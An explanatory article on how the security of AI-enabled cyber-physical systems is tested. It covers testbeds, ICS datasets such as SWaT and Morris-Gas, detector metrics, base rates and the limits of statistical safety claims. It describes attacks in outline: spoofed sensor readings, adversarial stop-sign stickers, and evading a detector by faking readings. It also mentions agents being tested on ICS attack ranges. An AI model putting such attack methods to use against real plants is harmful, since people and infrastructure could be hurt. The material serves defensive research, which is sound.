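# Testbeds, datasets and tools for evaluating the security of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: what is missing and why it slows research

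## What cyber-physical systems are and how their security is tested

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include waterworks, power grids, chemical plants, cars, drones and pacemakers. According to Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 to bring together problems that engineers in different industries had in common. The controllers, networks and operator stations that run a plant or utility make up an industrial control system (ICS). Computing that controls physical equipment is called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. In an AI-enabled CPS, a learned model handles perception, decision-making, control or attack detection.

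Security tests on such systems can do physical harm. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) points out that even a reboot, which is routine in an office, can mean shutting down a whole plant. Researchers therefore work mostly with recordings, simulations and laboratory rigs. Good ones are scarce enough that participants at a 2022 National Science Foundation meeting named test infrastructure as a leading obstacle to research.

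### One tank and its control loop

A village might get its water from a tank five metres tall, filled by a pump. A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves and breakers. An engineer has given the PLC two set points. The PLC starts the pump when the water falls below two metres and stops it when the water rises above four metres. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. The PLC takes a few milliseconds to go from reading its inputs to writing its outputs. An operator watches the level on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI) and can change the set points there.

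This is a closed loop, because the result of each command feeds back into the next one. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts it with an open loop, which follows fixed settings (such as a pump on a timer), and with manual mode, in which people control the system entirely.

Now suppose somebody replaces the sensor's reading with a constant 1.5 metres. The PLC starts the pump, as its program requires, and never stops it, while the operator's screen continues to show 1.5 metres. If the pump raises the level by two millimetres a second and nobody draws water, the water rises from the four-metre mark to the rim in a little over eight minutes.

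Cardenas identifies eight places in a loop like this where an attacker can interfere. The attacker can take over a sensor and send false readings, or delay or block real readings so that the controller works from old ones. The attacker can also forge commands at the controller, block them on the line, or make the pump do something other than what the controller ordered. The remaining three attacks are physically damaging the equipment, cutting off the supervisory computers, and impersonating those computers to change the settings. In the first publicly reported attack on a supervisory control system, at Maroochy Shire in Queensland in 2000, a contractor used a laptop to impersonate a pumping station. Over three months, more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage ran into parks, rivers and hotel grounds.

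Feedback makes these systems awkward to test. If one false reading causes the water in a tank to rise, all the true readings that follow change, and an operator who notices may step in and change them again. A test without this feedback can show that a reading was false, but not that the tank overflowed.

### AI as target, guard and attacker

AI comes into security testing in three roles, and each needs its own equipment.

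The AI in a cyber-physical system can be the target of an attack. A self-driving car, for example, runs a closed loop in which cameras and other sensors feed learned models that recognise objects, and other software plans a path and steers. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a structured survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", collected 53 papers on attacks and defences for such cars and found that more than 86% of the work concerned perception. Most of the attacks alter what the car's sensors pick up rather than tampering with its computers. Researchers have put printed patterns on stop signs, fired lasers to add false points to the picture from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light), and used sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. Testing such attacks requires a sensor and something for it to detect, and then a car or a driving simulator to find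 out what the resulting mistake leads to.

Industrial plants also contain AI models that attackers could target. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies, lists where models now run or might run. Some modern PLCs carry small pre-trained models, and other models are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble in plant data. Language models mostly run in the business network, and the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

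AI can also detect attacks. An attack detector is a program that raises an alarm when network traffic or process data (the time series of sensor readings and actuator states) suggest an attack. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate such programs, describes two quite different detectors. One learns from labelled examples of harmless and malicious network packets and classifies new packets one at a time. The other trains without attack data, searching a long record of normal operation for rules that always hold, such as "when the inlet valve is open, the level is below the maximum", and raises an alarm when new data break one. Both need recordings, but the packet classifier needs recordings of a system under attack, which few plant owners can supply.

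The third role is attacker. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools to run a command, read the result and choose what to try next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such agents on cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising or measuring attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI used two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Recorded data can't be used for these tests because the agent needs responses to commands that nobody foresaw. Testing whether an agent can cause physical damage also requires a real or simulated physical process connected to the controllers.

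### From recordings to running plants

The available test environments form a rough ladder, with cost and danger tending to rise from one rung to the next.

Researchers can simply download a recorded dataset and use it without endangering anyone. However, they cannot launch new attacks in it, as *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) notes, and the readings do not change when a detector or an operator reacts.

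A simulation imitates both the physical process and its controllers in software. Conti and colleagues estimate that it typically costs under $500. Researchers can use one to simulate a nuclear emergency in an ordinary laboratory, but simulations often omit communication delays and the unusual behavior of particular devices.

In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, real controllers run a simulated process. Researchers must buy industrial devices but not a plant, and the worst likely loss is a device. The test exposes flaws in the controllers, but errors in the process model also affect the results. Conti and colleagues are wary of the method because accurate models are hard to obtain.

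A physical testbed is a small working plant. The better-known ones, such as the SWaT water treatment testbed in Singapore, fall in the survey's top price band, above $10,000. An attack can break the equipment or delay the next run, for example when an emptied tank has to refill. A testbed also contains only some of the makes and generations of device found in industry.

To test a commercial product, such as a car from a dealer, researchers must buy it and find a safe place to test it, and a test that goes wrong can wreck the car or injure someone. The product is the same one people use, but testers can't inspect its internals, so they may see that it failed without being able to tell which component was responsible.

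The owner of a live system bears the consequences of any security test on it, and *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) rules out trying security controls there at all because a test could shut down the process. Testers can still observe the system under real operating conditions, but observation leaves out the deliberate attacks they would want to stage.

The worry about live systems is not exaggerated. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a security patch.

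*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes an HIL testbed in which an industrial PLC takes over part of the control of a simulated nuclear power plant. The full-scope simulator, of the grade used for training, calculates levels, flows and valve positions and sends them to the PLC, which sends commands back. Researchers can then tamper with the PLC's software and follow the effect on the simulated reactor.

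Researchers disagree about how realistic a testbed needs to be. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) argues that digital twins, which are software models of a particular installation, are now faithful enough for security research, and are cheaper and easier to reproduce than hardware. Physical testbeds are hard to reproduce. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) describes copying one as very time-consuming and often impractical, and *CoFacS* (2025) adds that model factories are expensive and can be damaged. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh argue that simulation cannot replace physical components, yet they rate the realism of digital twins as "very high", a grade above physical testbeds. That rating is hard to reconcile with their list of 20 twins, because 13 are purely virtual and a twin with no link to real equipment should be classed as a simulation.

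Whether software can stand in for a real plant in a security test probably depends on the attack. A forged network command can look much the same in both, but a flaw in the firmware of one make of PLC exists only in that PLC or in an exact copy of its code.

### How researchers score a test

A sticker that makes a car's camera software miss a stop sign may not make the car run the sign. Shen and colleagues call a test of one part alone, such as the object detector on a set of images, component-level evaluation. System-level evaluation runs the full chain of software in a closed loop and measures what the vehicle does. The two can give different results because the missed object may still be far away, or because the software that tracks objects from frame to frame may make up for the missed detection. Similarly, a false reading in the tank adds at most a centimetre of water if it lasts five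 seconds, but floods the site if it lasts an hour.

Researchers test an attack detector by training it on one part of a dataset, running it on another part and comparing its alarms with the labels. Whoever records the data adds these labels, which show whether an attack was under way at each moment. Labelling a physical process requires judgement because the effects of an attack can outlast it. If a false reading stops at noon but the tank stays overfull until 12:20, someone has to decide whether those twenty minutes count as part of the attack.

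Each moment then falls into one of four boxes. The figures here are invented, for a test of 10,000 moments:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Normal operation | 190 false positives | 9,310 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right: 400 out of 590, or 68%. Recall is the share of attack moments that set off an alarm: 400 out of 500, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a single number,

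F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here and is high only when both parts are high. The false-positive rate is the share of normal moments that set off an alarm: 190 out of 9,500, or 2%.

At one reading a second, a false-positive rate of two per cent produces 1,728 false alarms on a day when nothing happens. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to needless downtime. F1 poorly reflects this problem because it leaves out true negatives. None of the four measures shows whether an alarm came early enough for someone to stop the pump. In that sense, even a detector with excellent scores has passed only a component-level test.

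### Safety claims and security claims

In plant engineering, safety concerns physical harm to people and property, and security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They also need different evidence, because a safety claim is that harm is rare in the conditions of use, while a security claim is that a protection holds against an adversary who studies it and adapts.

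Suppose the tank has a backup, a float switch that cuts power to the pump at four and a half metres. If the normal shut-off and the switch each fail once in a thousand fillings, both fail together once in a million, provided the failures are independent. An attacker who can falsify the reading and disable the switch can make both fail together, so the safety figure can become invalid when the components behind it are compromised. Cardenas points out that protections against accidents assume independent, non-malicious failures, and that a wrong assumption is the easiest way in for an attacker. The Triton malware, discovered in the Middle East in 2017, targeted backups of this kind, the safety systems of an industrial plant, and caused at least one process to shut down.

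Detectors have the same problem. Suppose a detector checks that the water level in a tank is below the maximum whenever water is flowing in. If an attacker forges a pump command that overfills the tank, the detector raises an alarm. But an attacker who knows the rule can also falsify the level reading, so that the tank overflows without an alarm. High recall on a dataset does not show that the detector can catch this second attack unless the dataset includes it.

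Evidence for a security claim has to include adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence to get round it. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes one group that built defences that rely on solid objects blocking a lidar's view. The group then designed attacks on that assumption, but these failed to break the defences. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey reported any adaptive tests.

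## What a test result can prove: the statistics of security and safety claims

Even when no attacker adapts to the defence, a test result usually supports a weaker claim than its headline percentage suggests. People use counts, such as the attacks a detector caught or the miles a fleet drove without killing anyone, to predict what will happen in a real plant or on a real road next year. The prediction's reliability depends on the number of independent trials and how closely they resemble real use.

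### A few dozen attacks

Suppose a detector catches 30 of the 36 attacks in a dataset. Its detection rate is 83%, but a detector with a true rate of 75% could have done as well by luck, and one with a true rate of 90% could have done as badly. A confidence interval collects the true rates that are compatible with the count. The Wilson interval, which works well on small samples, keeps every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of trials. Solving that condition for p gives the two ends of the interval:

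[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 36, p̂ = 0.833 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 68% to 92%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated such a test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Ten times as many attacks with the same success rate would narrow the interval to between 79% and 87%. Even with a result of 36 out of 36, the interval would extend down to 90%.

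A rival detector that catches 33 of the 36 attacks looks better, but its interval runs from 78% to 97%. If it caught the same 30 attacks plus three more, the comparison rests on those three. When two equally good detectors disagree on three attacks, one of them will catch all three a quarter of the time, so the result shows neither that the rival is better nor that the two are equal. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports randomised trials with 2 events in 24 trials under attack and 1 in 25 clean trials. The exact interval for the first count runs from 1% to 27%, and the paper warns that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence.

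The useful sample size for a detection rate is much closer to the number of attacks than to the number of seconds they last, because readings within an attack are not independent. A detector that misses the first minute of a slow overfill will probably miss the second minute too. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test set from the SWaT water treatment testbed holds 449,920 readings, of which 12.14%, or about 54,600, fall within attacks. Treating each of these as a separate trial would wrongly shrink the interval around 83% to a third of a percentage point either side.

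### False alarms when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen, which is a property of the plant and not of the detector. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(normal) × P(alarm | normal)]

Suppose a detector checks one reading a second and raises an alarm on 90% of attack readings and 0.1% of normal ones. Attack readings make up 12.14% of the SWaT test set, so true alarms make up 0.1214 × 0.9 = 0.1093 of all readings and false alarms make up 0.8786 × 0.001 = 0.0009. Precision is therefore 0.1093 / 0.1102, or about 99%.

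If the same detector ran in a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, only one reading in 8,760 would be an attack reading. True alarms would make up 0.000103 of all readings and false alarms 0.001. Precision would fall to about 9%, and the operators would get about 86 false alarms a day. The table repeats the calculation for two other public datasets that Woo and colleagues describe: WADI, from a water distribution testbed, and HAI, from a hardware-in-the-loop rig with a boiler and a turbine.

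| Setting | Readings under attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT test set | 12.14% | 99% |
| WADI test set | 5.78% | 98% |
| HAI test set | 4.00% | 97% |
| Plant with one hour of attack a month | 0.14% | 55% |
| Plant with one hour of attack a year | 0.011% | 9% |

Even the 9% figure makes the detector look better than it is. All the true alarms fall within a single hour, so every alarm on the other days of the year is false. An operator who counts incidents instead of seconds could face as many as 31,500 false incidents for one real one, or fewer if false alarms come in bursts that the operator can dismiss together.

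The same conversion works on published scores. Woo and colleagues report 96% precision and 83% recall for their own detector on SWaT, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.45%. With one hour of attack a year, precision would be about 2%. This estimate is rough because Woo and colleagues score windows of 30 readings, and it assumes that the detector behaves in a new plant as it did on the recording. Recall is less informative where researchers use point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with a whole attack interval for one alarm inside it.

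The argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which uses the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms from a detector that never misses an intrusion would be real, as would 58% of the alarms from one that catches 70%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even the perfect detector would be right only about 2% of the time. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness, because a security officer soon learns to ignore it. The frequencies were assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledges, and plant owners today still have to guess at theirs, but the conclusion holds for any plausible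 guess.

Researchers have known about the base-rate problem for a quarter of a century and still get it wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a list by Arp and colleagues of ten recurring pitfalls in machine learning for security, one of which is neglecting the base rate.

### Harm too rare to observe

Safety claims often concern events that never occurred during the test. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

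(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

The rule also limits what a dataset can show about false alarms. SWaT's test set has about 395,300 normal readings. If a detector raised no false alarms on them, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 7.6 per million readings, which allows two false alarms every three days at one reading a second. The real bound is looser because neighbouring readings are not independent.

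*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. A fleet could show that it does no worse than human drivers on reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without one, and on reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without one.

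The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, requires 11 billion miles.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, called the 400 years that RAND derived from the 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumed only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. By the same arithmetic it would cover 275 million miles in about five months, and deployed fleets such as Waymo's now drive distances of that order. The objection is fair, but a larger fleet reduces only the time needed, not the miles, and it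 puts many cars on the road before anyone has the evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones was answering, defended RAND's logic and traced it to a 1993 paper he wrote with Bev Littlewood, which argued that test flights before certification add almost nothing to the evidence for a claim of one accident per billion flying hours.

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers on hazards that arise without any part breaking, uses the same formula. It sets the distance a car must drive without a harmful event at −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of harm and α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is worse than that. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that if the harmful event occurs before the end, the system has failed the test, and the tester may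 not extend the drive to get a better result. A developer who had planned from the start to tolerate one death would have needed about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Betschinske and colleagues also assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulated driving and splitting a rare event into more common steps. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could replace road testing entirely.

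Engineers have some evidence about a car's safety before it is tested on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far that evidence can reduce the test miles needed. Their method takes a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that this car is a hundred times safer than a person", and uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. With that belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim parity with human drivers at 95% confidence. If the engineers are only 10% sure, the figure rises to 476 million, well above RAND's. The reduction therefore depends on the earlier evidence, which someone has to justify separately.

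All these figures assume a constant failure rate, but a software update can change it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its 69 million miles and then receives a new software version. The new version needs another 19 million miles without a death if engineers are 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if they are 80% sure.

A safety claim also depends on the quality of the records behind it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a failure without showing whether the software braked unnecessarily or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also note that a driving system's successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

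### An attacker does not sample at random

Every interval and bound above assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet later. This is roughly true for traffic and weather but not for attacks, because attackers choose which cases the system meets.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) deals with accidents, but its formula also shows how safety and security figures differ. The formula multiplies a car's probability of failing in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs, then adds the results to get the overall failure probability. Suppose a car fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenarios, which make up 90% of its driving, in 1% of awkward ones, which make up 9%, and in 40% of a rare kind, which makes up the last 1%. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. An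 attacker who can bring about the rare kind at will changes those frequencies and can raise the failure rate to 40%. The security figure is therefore the highest failure rate among the scenarios an attacker can produce, rather than the weighted average used for safety.

The attacker also has time to look for that worst case. Suppose a detector misses one in a thousand variants of an attack. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 random variants without a miss to claim a miss rate below one in a thousand. An attacker with a copy of the detector who tries 3,000 random variants has a 95% chance of finding one that it misses, and can then use that variant every time. A directed search would probably need far fewer tries. The interval of 68% to 92% for the detector in the first example is also limited by how the 36 attacks were chosen. It covers, at most, further attacks that the same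 people might design in the same way.

Good test results can hide weaknesses in learned models and their defences. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that 90% accuracy under small, bounded changes to an image does not show which images are easiest to attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a case in which average robustness improved while worst-case robustness fell below random guessing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations use a fixed attack, and that defences typically look worse when the attacker can refine it.

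Statistics are still useful for some security claims. An intruder who reuses a stock tool without studying the plant may behave much like past intruders, so a sample of past attacks has some predictive value. Sampling also works once the attack is fixed. A tester can place the same sticker on the same stop sign, repeat the drive under random light and weather, and calculate a valid confidence interval for how often the car runs the sign. But no sample can show that nobody will find a more effective sticker.

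Testers can partly make up for this by attacking the defence themselves. One successful adaptive attack refutes the claim that the defence holds, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because the attacker may have been weak or had a small budget.

Automated worst-case search makes the effort more systematic. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) runs several search methods against each model, gives them a larger budget than the model had in training, and adds random sampling as a baseline. It limits its claims to the worst case this procedure found, and acknowledges that none of these steps guarantees finding the true worst case. Search tools also vary, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistencies in how researchers test attack algorithms can distort robustness results and create a false sense of security. Search is therefore good evidence for comparing two defences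 under equal effort, but weaker evidence that either would withstand a determined opponent.

Formal verification, unlike testing, can cover cases nobody tried. A proof can show that a controller's program stops the pump for every reading above four metres. But the proof covers only what is in the model, so a forged level reading can still make the tank overflow while the proof remains valid. A certificate for an image classifier typically covers changes up to a stated size, which a large sticker may exceed. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers could not yet prove the design of machine-learning software correct. They suggested relying more on simple safety subsystems that conventional methods can verify, such as one that brings the car to a stop. That seems sensible, provided the attacker cannot also reach the subsystem.

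### Errors in the simulator

Simulated miles are cheap, so it is natural to ask whether a simulator could supply the hundreds of millions that the rule of three demands. The trouble is that the count then describes the simulator. The gap between a simulated estimate and the real failure rate has two parts:

simulated estimate − real rate = (simulated estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − real rate)

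The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. The second is bias, which comes from whatever the simulator gets wrong about tyres, sensors, delays or other drivers, and more runs do not change it.

If a simulator records no deaths in a billion miles, the rule of three bounds its death rate at 0.3 per 100 million miles, well below the human rate of 1.09. But if the simulator might understate the real rate by as much as 1 per 100 million miles, the bound on the real rate is 1.3, which is too high to show parity with human drivers. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would lower the bound only to 1.03, and no number of miles would bring it below 1.

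Zhao and colleagues give an example with more common events. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but calculate only 83%. If the simulated rate stayed at 2.25%, more simulation runs could raise that confidence to at most about 85%, because they would not change the difference between the rates or the uncertainty from the small road sample. Agreement passes the threshold only after engineers improve the simulator. A final batch of 50,000 runs then gives a narrow interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, which excludes the road estimate of 3.4%.

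More useful methods use some of the testing budget to measure the gap between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes several such methods, some of which run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. The tester averages all the simulated results and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired scenarios. This corrects the simulator's bias on average, and if the simulator tracks reality well, it also reduces the number of real tests needed. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses the same kind of pairing, but its theory assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from real use, and it estimates average performance rather than the rare extremes that matter most for safety. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a bound on the gap across all of a system's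 states. The bound holds with a stated probability if the gap changes smoothly enough between the sampled points, but an attacker would look for places where it doesn't.

When harm is rare, pairing real and simulated tests runs into RAND's problem again. A few hundred real scenarios will normally contain no deaths, so a simulator that also produces none will appear to match them perfectly, even if it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that trust in a simulator also has to rest on the quality of its physical models and of its development, but they leave to future work a formal method for combining that evidence with the test counts.

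## What surveys of testbeds and datasets find missing

How much a detector's score can prove also depends on which plant, which attacks and which of the plant's devices the researchers recorded for the test data. Researchers studying industrial systems have few public datasets to choose from. Of the detector papers up to 2021 that used public data, about three-fifths used a recording from a water treatment rig in Singapore, one from a miniature gas pipeline in Mississippi, or both.

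### SWaT and Morris-Gas

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down treatment plant run by the iTrust research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Water passes through six stages: intake, chemical assessment and dosing, filtration, dechlorination, inorganic purification and disposal. Each stage has its own PLC, and a supervisory computer monitors the whole plant. The dataset records every sensor reading and actuator state once per second. Conti and colleagues count 51 of these values.

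The version of the SWaT dataset that nearly everyone uses, dated December 2015, covers eleven days of plant operation. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers launched 36 attacks over the next four. They attacked from a position between the PLCs and the supervisory computer, where they could interfere with messages and, for example, shut down a pump. Some attacks lasted for hours. This split suits detectors that train on normal operation alone. However, the researchers ran each attack only once, which makes the dataset a poor basis for measuring how reliably a detector catches a particular attack, and Lamberts and colleagues call it "nearly useless" for that purpose.

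iTrust has released more SWaT data since. Conti and colleagues counted seven collections by June 2020. One holds 136 hours of normal operation from 2017. Another covers about three hours in 2019, when one piece of malware tried to steal stored plant data and a second disrupted the sensor readings and the process. There are also recordings from live exercises in 2017 and 2019, which iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* describes. These releases do not add up to one large dataset, because the control logic for the actuators differs between them, and a detector trained on one may not work on the next. Most papers do not even say which release they used, though their descriptions almost always match the 2015 one.

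Morris-Gas, from Mississippi State University, records a much simpler process, with a pump, a release valve, a pressure sensor and one PLC that keeps the pressure steady. The devices communicate over Modbus, an industrial protocol that doesn't verify who sent a message. Each record is a single Modbus packet with its own label. The researchers wrote 35 attacks in seven categories. Some flood the connection, while others tamper with the process, for example by changing the target pressure. The researchers ran each attack several times, sometimes with slightly different settings, so a tester can estimate a detection rate for a single type of attack. But the dataset has no separate period of normal operation for training detectors that learn without attack data.

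Even the size of this dataset is uncertain. Lamberts and colleagues report 214,580 packets, of which 60,048 (28%) are attacks. Conti and colleagues report about 270,000 entries, of which 21.86% are attacks. The two descriptions are consistent if 214,580 counts only the normal packets, because adding the 60,048 attack packets gives a total of 274,628, of which 21.9% are attacks.

Scores on Morris-Gas and SWaT are hard to compare because recall is measured over packets in the first and over seconds of disturbance to the water process in the second. On Morris-Gas, a detector has to flag each bad packet as it arrives, while on SWaT an alarm at any time during an attack is arguably good enough.

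### WADI, BATADAL, HAI and EPIC

WADI is iTrust's water distribution testbed, an extension of SWaT with 123 sensors and actuators. Its main dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks intended to cut off the supply to consumers' tanks. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the centre reissued the data in 2019 without the readings from periods when the plant was unstable. In December 2023 it also recorded SWaT and WADI over the same 105 hours.

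The BATADAL dataset comes from a contest, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. The organisers simulated a medium-sized water distribution network with 43 monitored variables. Entrants got data from a year of normal operation and from six months with some of the attacks labelled, then had to find the attacks in four unlabelled months. The 14 attacks included replays, in which the attacker sends old readings to hide what is happening. Unlike most tests, the contest scored how quickly a detector reacted as well as how accurately it classified the readings. But simulated readings have little of the noise of real sensors, and Conti and colleagues point out that this makes the attacks easier to find.

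HAI is a South Korean dataset. *HAI 1.0* describes how Shin, Lee and colleagues connected a turbine rig, a boiler rig and a small water treatment rig through a hardware-in-the-loop simulator. The release that Conti and colleagues examined has seven days of normal operation and three days with 34 attack scenarios. *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest* presents a second release from 2021, which the makers developed after feedback from users. It has more data points and more attacks.

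EPIC (Electric Power and Intelligent Control) is iTrust's power testbed. Its dataset consists of eight half-hour scenarios of normal operation. In one, two generators powered SWaT, and in another they powered both SWaT and WADI. Researchers could use this setup to study how an attack on the electricity supply spreads to a waterworks, but the EPIC dataset contains no attacks. A separate dataset, Blaq_0, contains network traffic from a three-day hackathon in 2018 in which teams attacked EPIC.

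| Dataset | Source | Attacks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | Physical water treatment testbed | 36 | Free on request from iTrust |
| WADI | Physical water distribution testbed | 15 | Free on request from iTrust |
| EPIC | Physical power testbed | None | Free on request from iTrust |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network | 14 | Free download |
| HAI (first release) | Hardware-in-the-loop rig | 34 | Free download |
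| Morris-Gas | Miniature gas pipeline | 35 types, repeated | Free download |

iTrust offers its data to researchers anywhere in the world and says that a request may take up to three working days. It supplies the files as they are, and since July 2022 it has not answered questions about them. iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets* requires users to report their publications and forbids them to pass the data on, even privately. On a plain reading, someone who finds a wrong label may publish the correction but not the corrected file. The testbeds themselves are open too, at a price. iTrust rents remote access to SWaT, WADI and EPIC to researchers, governments and companies during Singapore office hours, with at least two days' notice.

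### Which data researchers used

Lamberts and colleagues searched four databases in December 2022 and counted how often each dataset was used in 609 papers, published up to 2021, that proposed an attack detector for industrial systems. Only 33.3% of the papers tested their detector on any public dataset. SWaT or Morris-Gas appeared in 20.4% of all papers. The average paper used 1.3 datasets, and 509 of the 609 used just one. Of the 35 public datasets in these papers, 16 appeared in a single paper each, so publishing a dataset is not enough to get people to use it.

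A second dataset often added little variety. The most common pairing was Morris-Gas and a water-tank dataset, which come from the same Mississippi laboratory and use the same protocol. Lamberts and colleagues found only seven papers that combined datasets from two different origins. The three network recordings among the nine most popular public datasets all contain Modbus traffic, although Modbus has only about a tenth of the market for industrial networks. Good results on all three therefore do not show whether a detector works on the protocols that most factories use.

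The papers were also hard to compare because they reported performance inconsistently. Lamberts and colleagues found 186 different performance measures, and 157 papers that gave no number. Of the 354 papers that gave accuracy, precision, recall or F1, only 82 gave all four. Just 48 papers reported how long the detector took to raise an alarm.

These figures are out of date, and some were already changing. Researchers published 28 such papers up to 2012 and 130 in 2021 alone, and by 2021 public datasets made up 54.7% of those in use. iTrust's *Impact of datasets* reports about 541 publications from the use of SWaT, 194 from WADI and 27 from EPIC, based on a Google Scholar search on 4 June 2026. The percentages in the older audit correspond to about 55 papers for SWaT and six for WADI. Part of the rise comes from the method, since iTrust counts every kind of publication and Lamberts and colleagues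 counted only detector papers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Use of these datasets has almost certainly grown a great deal, and use of WADI seems to have grown faster than use of SWaT. The new counts cover only iTrust's data, so they do not show whether papers still rely mostly on private recordings.

### What 83 datasets contain

If researchers mostly keep to a few datasets, they could use more of the others. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) looks at what the others offer. It is a meta-review of 18 studies from 2019 to 2026, most of them surveys, and it sorts the 83 datasets they discuss along five dimensions.

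To illustrate the dimensions, suppose an intruder tricks a clerk at a water company into opening an attachment, steals a password, moves from the office network to an engineer's computer, and raises a tank's set point until the tank overflows. Somebody records part of the attack and publishes the recording.

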